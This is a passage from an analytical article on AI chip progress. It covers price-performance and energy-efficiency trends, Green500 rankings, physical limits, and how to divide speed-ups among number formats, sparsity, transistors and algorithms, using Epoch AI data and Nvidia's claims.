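| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | How much cheaper do better algorithms make it to run an open model at a fixed level of performance? |

Two of the small-scale rates, 1.57 and 1.6, are almost identical but measure different things. Patel and Han's 1.57 includes gains from better data, and their gain from model recipes alone is only 1.24 a year. The speedrun's rate is 1.6 even though its data was fixed after the starting point. Contestants could tune every detail for one model size and one loss target, while Patel and Han used published recipes largely as they were. Without that much tuning, a developer training a small model would probably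 get a gain from new model designs closer to 1.24 than to 1.6.

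## Performance per dollar and per watt

A fixed amount of training compute costs less when chips do more operations per dollar or use less electricity per operation. Both measures have improved steadily since 2000, though more slowly than the speed of the largest machines.

### What goes into a price-performance figure

> price-performance = operations per second ÷ price

An H100 performs 38 gigaFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic per dollar at its 2025 price of about $26,000. Another analyst could easily get a different figure.

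The number format can change which chip is the best buy. In Epoch AI's data up to 2023, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX did the most 32-bit operations per dollar. In the 4-bit integer format INT4, Nvidia's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon, because the Nvidia card has matrix units for narrow formats.

Prices are uncertain too, because most AI chips have no single list price. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from reported deals, order values and executives' statements. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their own chips for internal use and cloud rental, so for those chips Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. By these estimates, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Part of that gap is Nvidia's profit margin, and an outside buyer would probably pay more for the TPU than Google does.

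If a chip is available only for rent, analysts have to compare its hourly price with the purchase prices of other chips. In its study of chips up to 2023, Epoch AI spread purchase prices over two years of use and assumed cloud companies made a 40% profit on rentals. Running at its 16-bit peak for two years, an H100 would do about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of its purchase price. Over four years it would do twice as many, so doubling the assumed lifetime raises the figure as much as doubling the chip's speed at the same price.

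Inflation makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI's recent growth rate is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in current dollars.

An analyst also has to choose whether to measure the best chip available or the average chip sold. The TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold in late 2025. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 accounted for 11% of spending in early 2025, and without it the average performance per dollar for that quarter would have been 9% higher.

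### The average AI chip sold since 2023

Epoch AI's sales-weighted estimate covers 24 chips. For each quarter, Epoch divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total amount spent on them. A line fitted to these quarterly figures gives a growth rate of 49% a year.

From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year. It was flat at first, rose steeply from late 2024 and had almost levelled off again by the end of 2025. A line fitted to a curve of that shape is steeper than a line between its end points, so it gives a higher rate.

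Most of the gain came from buyers switching to newer chips. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave 25% more performance per dollar than one bought in early 2023, because its price fell while other prices rose. But by then, Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of spending. Of these, the GB200 gives 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the GB300 gives 2.33 times.

### Counting bits as well as operations

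Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations per second:

> bit-normalised throughput = peak operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones. Multiplying operations per second by bit width gives 15,840 trillion in both cases, so halving the width of the numbers brings no gain by that measure.

Measurements in this unit still depend partly on the number format. The GB300 is six times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, although 4-bit numbers are only a quarter as wide. Its bit-normalised throughput is therefore 1.5 times as high when calculated from the 4-bit figure as from the 16-bit figure.

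Epoch AI compares the GB300 with the P100 of 2016 and finds that the newer chip has roughly 200 times the performance. In 16-bit arithmetic, the P100 does about 21 teraFLOP/s and the GB300 does between 2,250 and 2,500, depending on the version. That makes the GB300 only 107 to 119 times as fast, so the factor of 200 probably relies on its 4-bit speed.

| P100 to GB300 | Bit-normalised | 16-bit only |
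|---|---|---|
| Performance | about 200× | about 110× |
| Price after inflation | 5.5× | 5.5× |
| Performance per dollar | 37× | about 20× |
| Growth per year over nine years | 49% | about 40% |

A buyer who still trains in 16 bits has gained about half as much per dollar as the headline comparison suggests.

### Older trends at a fixed number format

An earlier Epoch AI study covered 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. Its results, converted here from doubling times to annual growth, differ according to which chips it counts:

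| Chips | Period | Format | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 33% | 29–36% |
| 91 GPUs with 16-bit figures | 2006–2021 | FP16 | 35% | 21–51% |
| 57 GPUs that were the best buy in their month | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 26% | 22–31% |
| 26 GPUs common in AI research | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 40% | 25–57% |
| 33 AI chips from the later study | 2010–2023 | FP32 | 39% | 27–54% |
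| AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Bit-normalised | 49% | 36–66% |

The intervals are 95% for the first four rows and 90% for the last two. The intervals for AI chips overlap so much that the 49% rate is weak evidence of an acceleration.

The GPUs common in AI research may have improved faster than the rest because laboratories had more money to spend. If a laboratory buys mid-range GPUs one year and the best ones a few years later, its chips improve faster than the market. Epoch AI therefore thinks a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% a year, better reflects progress in the hardware itself. The GPUs with the highest performance per dollar improved even more slowly, so the average GPU was catching up with them.

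Small samples explain some of the more extreme earlier estimates. One study found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years, but that 16-bit performance per dollar on chips with a combined multiply-add step doubled every 1.8 years. Epoch AI notes that the faster trend was based on only nine data points. Under "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, GPU speed grows 25-fold every five years, or 90% a year, without adjusting for price. In Epoch AI's data, GPU speed grew only about 35% a year.

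Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks 32-bit performance using Epoch AI's data and purchase prices in 2024 dollars. It includes only GPUs that were used to train a large AI model or designed for machine learning. Using a single format makes old and new chips comparable, but a 32-bit series leaves out most of the benefit of matrix units. According to Epoch AI, AI chips with matrix units are on average about 8 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the H100 is about 15 times as fast. Developers who switched from 32-bit to 16-bit training got this one-time speedup in addition to the gains in the series.

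### Why official chip prices stopped falling

Economists have longer records for ordinary processors, because statistical agencies need price indexes to convert spending on computers into quantities. A common method is the matched-model index, which follows the price of the same model from one period to the next.

Suppose a company sells a processor for $300. A year later, it introduces one that is 1.5 times as fast for the same price. If it cuts the old model to $200, a matched-model index falls by a third, and so does the price of a given amount of speed. If it leaves the old model at $300 until buyers have switched, the price of speed still falls by a third for anyone who buys the new model, but the index doesn't change.

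The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that Intel moved towards the second kind of pricing in the mid-2000s. The official US producer price index then showed processor prices falling by less than 10% a year. The economists instead used a hedonic index, which estimates by regression how much buyers pay for performance, so a faster chip at the same price counts as a price cut. It showed prices falling by roughly 40% a year around 2010.

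A 40% annual fall in price means 67% more performance per dollar each year. Single-thread speed grew only 23% a year from 2003 to 2011 and under 12% a year over the next four years, so a large part of that gain would have to come from extra cores or cheaper chips. Another economist, Kenneth Flamm, also adjusted for quality and found that the decline in processor prices had slowed markedly since the 1990s. The official index probably exaggerated the slowdown, but the slower growth in processor speed suggests that much of it was real.

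### Koomey's law

Powering an AI chip costs much less than buying it. An H100 that draws 700 watts for four years uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $2,000, or 8% of the chip's price, excluding cooling. Performance per watt matters more for large machines, because the building and grid connection limit how much power they can draw.

Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observation that the number of computations per unit of energy doubles at a regular rate. The doubling time was about 1.6 years from the 1940s to 2000 and has been about 2.6 years since then.

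The end of Dennard scaling accounts for much of the change. When voltages fell along with transistor size, each generation cut the energy per switch by a factor of about 2.8. With a new generation every two years, this alone would double efficiency every 1.3 years. At a fixed voltage, the energy falls by a factor of only 1.4 per generation, so efficiency takes four years to double. The actual rate since 2000 lies between these two rates, probably because voltages kept falling for a few years and designers found other ways to save energy.

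The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved at about the same rate as that of other processors since 2000. In Epoch AI's study of chips up to 2023, 32-bit operations per watt doubled every 3.0 years for AI chips and every 2.7 years for GPUs in general. These figures use thermal design power, the heat a cooling system must remove, which only approximates the electricity a chip uses. Rahman's rate for leading AI chips is faster, at 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years.

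Manufacturers' figures for three recent Nvidia chips give a similar result at a fixed 8-bit format. The power figure for the B300 is the top of the range for Blackwell.

| Chip | Year | 8-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | Maximum power (watts) | Trillion operations/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 1,980 | 700 | 2.8 |
| B300 | 2025 | 5,000 | 1,400 | 3.6 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 | 2,300 | 7.6 |

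Performance per watt rose 2.7-fold in four years, a doubling every 2.8 years. Nearly all of the gain came with Rubin. The B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic but uses twice the power.

### The Green500

The Green500 ranks the machines on the TOP500 list by their speed per watt on HPL, the FP64 benchmark. In June 2026 the leader was KAIROS, a small French machine with Nvidia GH200 chips, at 73.28 gigaFLOP/s per watt. It had also led the previous list with the same score, according to TOP500.

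Efficiency at the top of the list has barely improved since 2024. TOP500 (2024) reported that ROMEO-2025, then in second place, achieved 70.9 gigaFLOP/s per watt in November 2024, only 3% below KAIROS's later score. ROMEO-2025 was still second in June 2026.

The full ranking from TOP500 (2026) suggests why:

| Nvidia chip | Year of chip | Best system in the top 100 (gigaFLOP/s per watt) |
|---|---|---|
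| A100 | 2020 | 36.7 |
| H100 and GH200 | 2022 | 73.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 31.5 |

Efficiency doubled from the first generation to the second, then fell by more than half. The top 100 includes only one B200 system, and a better-tuned one might score well above 31.5 gigaflops per watt. But the B200 also has a lower FP64 matrix rate than the H100. The Green500 therefore shows no progress over a period when AI chips became much more efficient at AI arithmetic.

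Efficiency also differs between machines with the same chip. Santos Dumont in Brazil has the same listed processor, chassis and network as KAIROS, but scores 45.8. TOP500 notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as machines get larger, but Santos Dumont is only about five times as fast as KAIROS, so size is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The leaders' scores may also reflect how their operators measured them. KAIROS, the Green500 leader, has a listed speed of 3.05 petaFLOP/s and a listed power of 46 kilowatts, which gives only 66 gigaFLOP/s per watt. Its higher official score probably comes from a separate run with power-saving settings. The same division gives 65.4 for HPC7, an Italian machine that is almost 190 times as fast and ranks sixth in the world for speed. That matches HPC7's official score. On this simpler measure, the two machines are about equally efficient.

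A whole machine is less energy-efficient than its processors. *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) lists an FP64 peak of 60.3 teraFLOP/s at 690 watts for LineShine's LX2 processor, or 87 gigaFLOP/s per watt. The whole machine achieves 52 gigaFLOP/s per watt. It reaches 80% of its peak on HPL, which lowers the 87 to 70. If its 45,360 processors all draw 690 watts, they use 31.3 of the machine's 42.2 megawatts, and the power used by everything else accounts for the remaining drop to 52.

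### The physical floor

Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of energy as heat:

> minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives its value at room temperature as 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules and cites an experimental confirmation from 2012.

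KAIROS uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules for each FP64 operation. The floor for such an operation depends on how many bits the circuit erases:

| Bits erased per operation | Minimum energy (joules) | KAIROS's energy use relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 64, if one result replaces two inputs | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 75 million times |
| 2,809, one for each pair of significand bits in a multiplication | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 million times |

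Even the smaller gap leaves room for almost 21 doublings, which would take 54 years at one every 2.6 years. Cooling the computer lowers the limit in the formula, but a refrigerator needs at least as much energy as the cooling saves. In principle, a reversible circuit, which keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, can avoid the limit. Markov reports that superconducting circuits have done so at 4 kelvins, but apparently can't be made large enough to be useful.

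Ordinary transistors will reach other limits much sooner. Markov puts the lowest workable supply voltage at about 200 millivolts, a fifth of the usual level in 2014. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so that reduction would cut it by a factor of 25. Circuits that operate near or below the threshold voltage might use 100 times less energy, but they would be slower.

Markov estimates that wires and the circuits that boost their signals use 30 to 60% of a chip's energy, so better transistors alone can't deliver savings on that scale. At 50%, a chip whose other transistors used no energy would be only twice as efficient. In 2023, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu considered switching, wiring and leakage together and estimated that conventional chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient as they were then. If efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, chips would reach that limit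 in about 20 years.

Buyers may not want the most energy-efficient chip that physics allows. Suppose a low-voltage version of the H100 used a hundredth of the energy per operation but ran at a tenth of the speed. A buyer replacing one ordinary H100 would need ten of them and, if each cost as much as the ordinary chip, would spend an extra $234,000 on chips to save about $2,000 of electricity over four years.

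## Dividing a speed-up among its causes

Price and power comparisons both start from a chip's speed, and some of the fastest-growing speed figures come from Nvidia. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports that IEEE Spectrum coined the name "Huang's law" for the company's rapid gains and that a Wall Street Journal column popularised it.

### Nvidia's own breakdown

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) puts the gain at 1,000-fold in ten years, a doubling every year, and attributes it to four causes. Dally's 2024 update raised the total to about 5,000-fold in twelve years and added die size as a fifth cause.

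| Cause | Ten years to 2023 | Twelve years to 2024 | Share of the twelve-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Die area | not listed | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |

The shares again use logarithms. The share for number formats is ln 32 ÷ ln 4,800 = 3.47 ÷ 8.48, or 41%. The complex instructions are mainly matrix-unit instructions.

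Without the gains from number formats and sparsity, the total falls to 75-fold, or 43% a year. This is fairly close to the 36% a year that Rahman found for AI chips at a fixed 16-bit format. Most of the difference between Huang's law and the ordinary trend therefore comes from using fewer bits and counting skipped operations.

Dally's chart puts all the chips on one axis, labelled in INT8 operations, but only some of the figures are for INT8:

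| Chip | Trillion operations a second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| K20X | 3.94 | FP32 |
| M40 | 6.84 | FP32 |
| P100 | 21.2 | FP16 |
| V100 | 125 | FP16, matrix units |
| Quadro 8000 | 261 | INT8, matrix units |
| A100 | 1,248 | INT8, sparse |
| H100 | 4,000 | 8-bit, sparse |
| B200 | 20,000 | FP4, sparse |

A chart that actually plotted INT8 performance would look very different. The launch specifications reproduced in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* list Rubin at 250 trillion INT8 operations per second, slightly fewer than the Quadro 8000 of 2018. The figure is low mainly because Nvidia has moved most of its 8-bit hardware to FP8.

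The split between formats and instructions is also uncertain, because Dally gives round factors without deriving them. On a single Nvidia chip, halving the number of bits has typically doubled the peak speed, so three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, would give a factor of 8 rather than Dally's 32. His earlier factor of 16, for going from 32 bits to 8, is closer to the energy saving in the arithmetic circuits. In his table for a 45 nm process, an FP32 multiplication and addition together use 4.6 picojoules, while an 8-bit multiplication followed by a 32-bit integer addition uses 0.3 picojoules, about 15 times less.

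The V100 shows why it is hard to choose between the two rules. According to Nvidia's 2019 datasheet, it does 15.7 teraFLOP/s in FP32 and 125 in its 16-bit matrix units, a ratio of 8. The matrix units contributed a factor of 4 if halving the bits is worth a factor of 2, but only 2 if it is worth 4, as the energy figures suggest. Applying the factor-of-2 rule to the whole twelve years would leave a factor of 50 for instructions and reduce the share of the gain due to formats from 41% to about 25%, without changing the total gain.

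### Structured sparsity

Structured sparsity puts zeros in predictable positions so that a chip can skip multiplying by them without changing the result. In the 2:4 pattern that Nvidia introduced with the A100, at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions and does half as many multiplications.

Suppose four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.6, and the inputs are 2, 3, 4 and 1. The full result is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.1. Setting the two weights closest to zero to exactly zero changes the result to 1.2, a small error. But if the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, removing the two smallest changes the result from 4.5 to 2.5. The pattern requires removing two weights from every group of four, even when all four matter.

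Merritt's article for Nvidia describes structured sparsity as simplifying a model's weights without reducing its accuracy, but Chu and colleagues report that very few developers used it, especially at low precision, because accuracy suffered. In response, AMD dropped support for it in the MI355X's block-scaled formats, and Nvidia gave the GB300 50% more dense 4-bit throughput than its predecessor but the same sparse throughput. Nvidia's change cuts the advertised benefit of sparsity from 2-fold to 1.33-fold.

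Even a sparse model that keeps its accuracy may run less than twice as fast as the dense one. Each group of four 8-bit weights keeps two, and recording the position of each takes two bits, so the group shrinks from 32 bits to 20. If reading the weights takes most of the time, as it often does in text generation, the speed-up is at most 1.6-fold. It is reasonable to include a factor of two for sparsity in a list of peak speeds, but few users have seen that gain.

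### From the P100 to Rubin

Nvidia's P100 (2016) and Rubin (2026) are a decade apart. The P100 datasheet lists no format narrower than 16 bits, so the 8-bit and 4-bit rows below compare Rubin with the P100's FP16 speed. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia's current specifications.

| Format on Rubin | P100 (teraFLOP/s) | Rubin (teraFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 5.3 | 33 | 6.2 |
| FP32 | 10.6 | 130 | 12 |
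| FP16 | 21.2 | 4,000 | 189 |
| FP8, dense | 21.2 (FP16) | 17,500 | 825 |
| NVFP4, dense | 21.2 (FP16) | 35,000 | 1,650 |
| NVFP4, sparse | 21.2 (FP16) | 50,000 | 2,360 |

All six ratios compare the same two chips, the P100 and Rubin. Over ten years, the smallest ratio corresponds to growth of 20% a year and the largest to 117%. A large part of the jump in the ratio from FP32 to FP16 comes from matrix units, which the P100 lacked. Compared with the V100, which had them, Rubin is only 32 times as fast in FP16.

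Programs limited by memory bandwidth gain much less than the 4-bit ratios suggest. The P100 can read 732 gigabytes a second from memory and Rubin 19.2 terabytes, a 26-fold increase. Rubin's launch specifications listed 22 terabytes a second, but Chu and colleagues had expected early shipments to fall short of that.

Nvidia lists the two NVFP4 speeds as 35 petaFLOP/s for "training" and 50 for "inference". According to the footnotes on its current page, the training figure is dense and the inference figure is sparse. The labels alone could suggest that the chip has different hardware for each, and the launch table in Mujtaba's article has no footnote on the 50.

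The dense figure follows directly from the hardware. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin has 224 processing blocks, each of which can do 32,768 4-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle at 2.38 GHz. Counting each multiply-add as two operations:

> 224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 billion = 34.9 petaFLOP/s

The 50 petaFLOP/s figure also depends on the data. Chu and colleagues (February 2026) describe a circuit that detects and removes zeros as they pass through, leaving all other values unchanged, so the chip gets closer to 50 petaFLOP/s when the data contains more zeros. They add that many engineers doubt the circuit will work well and that the figure could turn out to be "purely marketing".

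Nvidia gave a different account in a later talk. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a more general version of the 2:4 pattern that also skips values near zero and that developers have to switch on. Unlike skipping zeros, skipping small values can change the answer. Nvidia showed test scores close to those of dense arithmetic and said that most models need no changes. Those were its own tests, so the 50 petaFLOP/s figure is best read as an upper limit for models that tolerate the approximation.

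### "40 million times" in ten years

Nvidia claims a far larger gain for complete systems. In his keynote at the company's GTC conference, Huang (2026, *Transcript*) said that the Vera Rubin platform delivers 40 million times more compute than Nvidia offered ten years earlier. The baseline is fairly clearly the DGX-1 of April 2016, the computer Huang begins with. Its 170 teraFLOP/s matches the combined FP16 speed of its eight P100s.

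The keynote gives no total speed or number format for the other end of the comparison. Multiplying 170 teraFLOP/s by 40 million gives 6.8 zettaFLOP/s (a zetta is a thousand exa). None of the systems in Nvidia's specifications matches that:

| System | Peak NVFP4 speed, sparse | Ratio to the DGX-1 |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | 50 petaFLOP/s | 290 |
| One rack of 72 GPUs | 3.6 exaFLOP/s | 21,000 |
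| A 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 GPUs | 2 zettaFLOP/s | 12 million |
| System needed for the claim | 6.8 zettaFLOP/s | 40 million |

If Huang meant peak 4-bit speed, the system would need about 136,000 GPUs, or 3.4 of these data centres. The 40 million would then consist of:

- 17,000 times as many GPUs
- 189 times the 16-bit speed per GPU
- 8.75 times more from going from 16-bit to dense 4-bit arithmetic
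- 1.43 times more from sparsity

On a logarithmic scale, 56% of the gain would come from buying more GPUs. The system would draw about 340 megawatts, compared with 2.4 kilowatts for the GPUs in a DGX-1. This breakdown depends on a guess about the end point, and "compute" may have meant something other than peak arithmetic. Without a stated end point, readers can infer little from the claim about progress in chips.

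### The accelerator wall

Dally credits the manufacturing process with only 13% of the gain in AI chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, reach nearly the opposite result for other specialised chips. They built a model of how fast a chip should be, given its transistors, clock rate and power limit, using datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. They then divided each measured gain by the gain that the model predicts:

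> specialisation return = measured gain ÷ gain from better transistors and more of them

Chips for mining Bitcoin do one fixed calculation, called a hash, as often as possible. Over about three and a half years, the number of hashes per second per square millimetre of chip rose 510-fold. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, and the remaining factor of 1.7 is the specialisation return. Measured on a logarithmic scale, better transistors account for 92% of the gain.

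| Type of chip | Measured gain | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners, per mm² | 510 | 1.7 |
| GPUs, frame rates in games | 13–16 | 1.0–1.6 |
| Video decoders | 64 | below 1 for the fastest |
| Reprogrammable chips running AlexNet | about 24 | up to 6 |

The fastest video decoder had a 64-fold gain over the oldest one, less than the model predicted from its higher clock rate and roughly 36 times as many transistors. The neural network chips did better, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute to the field being new, but the return had stopped rising for the fastest designs.

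The two breakdowns treat extra transistors differently. If a newer process lets a designer put ten times as many multipliers on a chip, Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit the process with the gain, while Dally credits much of it to the formats and instructions that let each multiplier do more with less circuitry. The blog Computer Architecture Today makes the same argument as Fuchs and Wentzlaff about graphics, where designers gain speed by adding parallel units, which require more transistors.

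Counting transistors gives hardware a larger share of the speed-up than Dally's factors do. The M40, the second chip on Dally's chart, has 8 billion transistors, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator*. Blackwell has 208 billion, 26 times as many, and its peak speed on the chart is about 2,900 times the M40's. On a logarithmic scale, the extra transistors account for 41% of that gain, while Dally's factors for process and die area account for only 21%. Including clock speed, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff do, could raise the hardware share further.

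The two analyses also use different baselines. Fuchs and Wentzlaff mostly compare one specialised chip with another. In their data, the best Bitcoin chip was almost 600 times as fast per square millimetre as the worst, but about 600,000 times as fast as an ordinary CPU. The one-time switch from CPUs to specialised chips therefore brought a factor of about 1,000. Dally's period includes several such switches, because it begins before matrix units and covers three halvings of the number format. Bitcoin chips can't gain speed by shortening the number format, because a hash computed with fewer bits would be wrong.

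Recent Nvidia chips fit both accounts, depending on the number format. From the H100 to Rubin, the transistor count rose 4.2-fold and dense FP16 speed rose 4.0-fold, so speed per transistor fell slightly. In FP8, where Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's matrix units, speed rose 8.8-fold, about twice as much as the transistor count. Sixteen-bit arithmetic now resembles the mature tasks in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's study, while narrower formats are still gaining more speed than the added transistors alone would provide.

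The process factor also depends on whether it refers to peak speed or to a whole program. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, models a chip of about 800 mm² moving from a 12 nm process to a 3 nm one. Peak arithmetic speed rises 14.5-fold, because density rises 6.7-fold and the clock rate 2.2-fold. But if a language model spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on reading memory and 10% on delays, the whole program speeds up only 2.9-fold. This calculation assumes that a better process does not increase memory bandwidth. The result is close to Dally's factor of 3, but it doesn't confirm his estimate, which is for peak speed.

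The "wall" in the paper's title is the point at which transistors stop improving and designers can improve chips only through specialisation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that 5 nm would be the last process and projected that GPUs would become only 1.4 to 2.5 times faster at graphics. Manufacturers have since moved on to 3 nm and 2 nm, so the paper placed the wall too early. But performance gains do depend on transistors, and density now increases only slightly with each generation.

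### When hardware and algorithm gains multiply

Fuchs and Wentzlaff define specialisation as whatever the transistor model does not explain. Their two factors therefore always multiply to the measured gain, even if the causes affect each other. The common claim that a 10-fold hardware gain and a 10-fold algorithmic gain make a program 100 times faster needs stronger assumptions:

1. The old and new methods do the same task equally well.
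2. Each method needs the same number of operations on both machines.
3. Each machine performs both methods' operations at the same rate.
4. No change counts as both a hardware gain and an algorithmic gain.

Under the first three assumptions, the new method divides the number of operations by a factor A, and the new machine multiplies the rate at which they run by a factor H. The program becomes A × H times faster, whichever change comes first. Under the fourth assumption, no gain is counted in both the estimate of A and the estimate of H.

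The third assumption fails when a method suits one machine better than another. Suppose the old machine does 1 trillion operations a second with either method, while the new machine does 4 trillion with the old method and 16 trillion with the new method, which consists mostly of matrix multiplication.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old method, 100 trillion operations | 100 seconds | 25 seconds |
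| New method, 80 trillion operations | 80 seconds | 5 seconds |

The total speed-up is 20-fold, but the credit depends on which change comes first:

| Order of counting | Credit to hardware | Credit to the method |
|---|---|---|
| New machine first | 4 | 5 |
| New method first | 16 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean of the two orders | 8 | 2.5 |

In each row, the credits multiply to 20. If an analyst measures both changes from the original starting point, the gains are 4 and 1.25, which multiply to only 5. The remaining factor of 4 appears only when someone makes both changes. The geometric mean follows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a contribution over every possible order. It treats both causes alike, but it doesn't predict what either change would do alone. A user who keeps the old method gets a 4-fold speed-up from the new machine, not the 8-fold gain that the geometric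 mean credits to it.

Real methods can be more extreme. FP64 emulation takes more operations than native arithmetic, yet it multiplies large matrices far faster on the GB300 and slightly faster on the GH200. Similarly, the newest solver in the SAT experiment ranked first only on the newer computer.

Often one of the four measurements is missing. In the 2023 talk, Dally reports that new software made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on MLPerf training tests, and that an H100 with new software was up to 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 results. If both figures come from the same test, the H100 was 2.7 times as fast as an A100 with new software. The H100's gain with the original software is unknown, so these figures don't show how much the gain from one change depends on the other.

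The second assumption can fail too. A 4-bit format may need extra training to reach the same quality. Some training methods save more as the computing budget grows, so a larger machine increases the algorithmic gain.

### Counting a format twice

Number formats are easy to count twice because they belong to both hardware and software. A chip needs circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and a developer needs a training method that tolerates it. The peak speeds of Nvidia's last two generations form a two-by-two table of their own:

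| | 16-bit (teraFLOP/s) | 4-bit, dense (teraFLOP/s) | Gain from the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 35,000 | 8.75 |
| Gain from the chip | 1.6 | 3.5 | 14 for both |

Moving from 16-bit arithmetic on the GB200 to 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin raises peak speed by a factor of 14. This divides into 4 for the format and 3.5 for the chip if the format is counted first, or 1.6 for the chip and 8.75 for the format if the chip is counted first. Both are correct. But attributing the full 14 to hardware and then multiplying by 8.75 for a new 4-bit training method wrongly counts the format change twice and gives 122.

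It is easy to count the same gain twice when combining published estimates. Whitfill's 707-fold speed-up for a small GPT-2 already includes the benefit of 16-bit arithmetic, so multiplying it by a chip speed-up measured from FP32 to FP16 would count that benefit again. Sparsity can also be counted twice, because a model with fewer non-zero weights can be counted as an algorithmic improvement when the chip's advertised speed already assumes that some weights are zero.

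In 2024, Dally forecast a further 10-fold gain from sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised models. Multiplying these gives a total gain of 100- to 1,000-fold, but only if the models' savings do not also come from sparsity and shorter number formats.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A speed-up has a clear meaning only if the new system does the same task as the old one. Peak speeds don't meet this condition because they don't refer to any task. The quality of the answers also has to stay the same, as in MLPerf's training tests.

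To isolate the chip's contribution, an analyst should also hold the number format constant and count only dense operations. A user who cares only about the final answer can let the format change, as long as the answer's quality stays the same. The speed-up for that user may well be larger, but part of it comes from the work of the people who made the narrower format usable.

The table compares the P100 and Rubin under these conditions, then adjusts for chip area, power or price. The adjustments assume that each of Rubin's two dies is 800 mm² and that Rubin's maximum power is 2,300 watts.

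| What stays fixed | Gain from the P100 to Rubin |
|---|---|
| Nothing: FP16 against sparse NVFP4 | 2,360 |
| Dense operations | 1,650 |
| Dense operations and 16-bit format | 189 |
| The same, per mm² of silicon | 72 |
| The same, per watt | 25 |
| The same, per dollar | at most 34, if Rubin costs no less than a GB300 |

The last three rows are alternatives, because dividing by area, power and price together would count Rubin's larger size three times. The right choice depends on what limits the buyer. A data centre with a fixed grid connection should compare speed per watt. Limiting Rubin to 1,800 watts reduces its speed by less than its power, so the gain per watt is then between 25 and 31. A buyer with a fixed budget also has to include the price of the equipment around the chip, since a Rubin GPU comes in a rack with processors, switches and liquid cooling that a P100 did not need.
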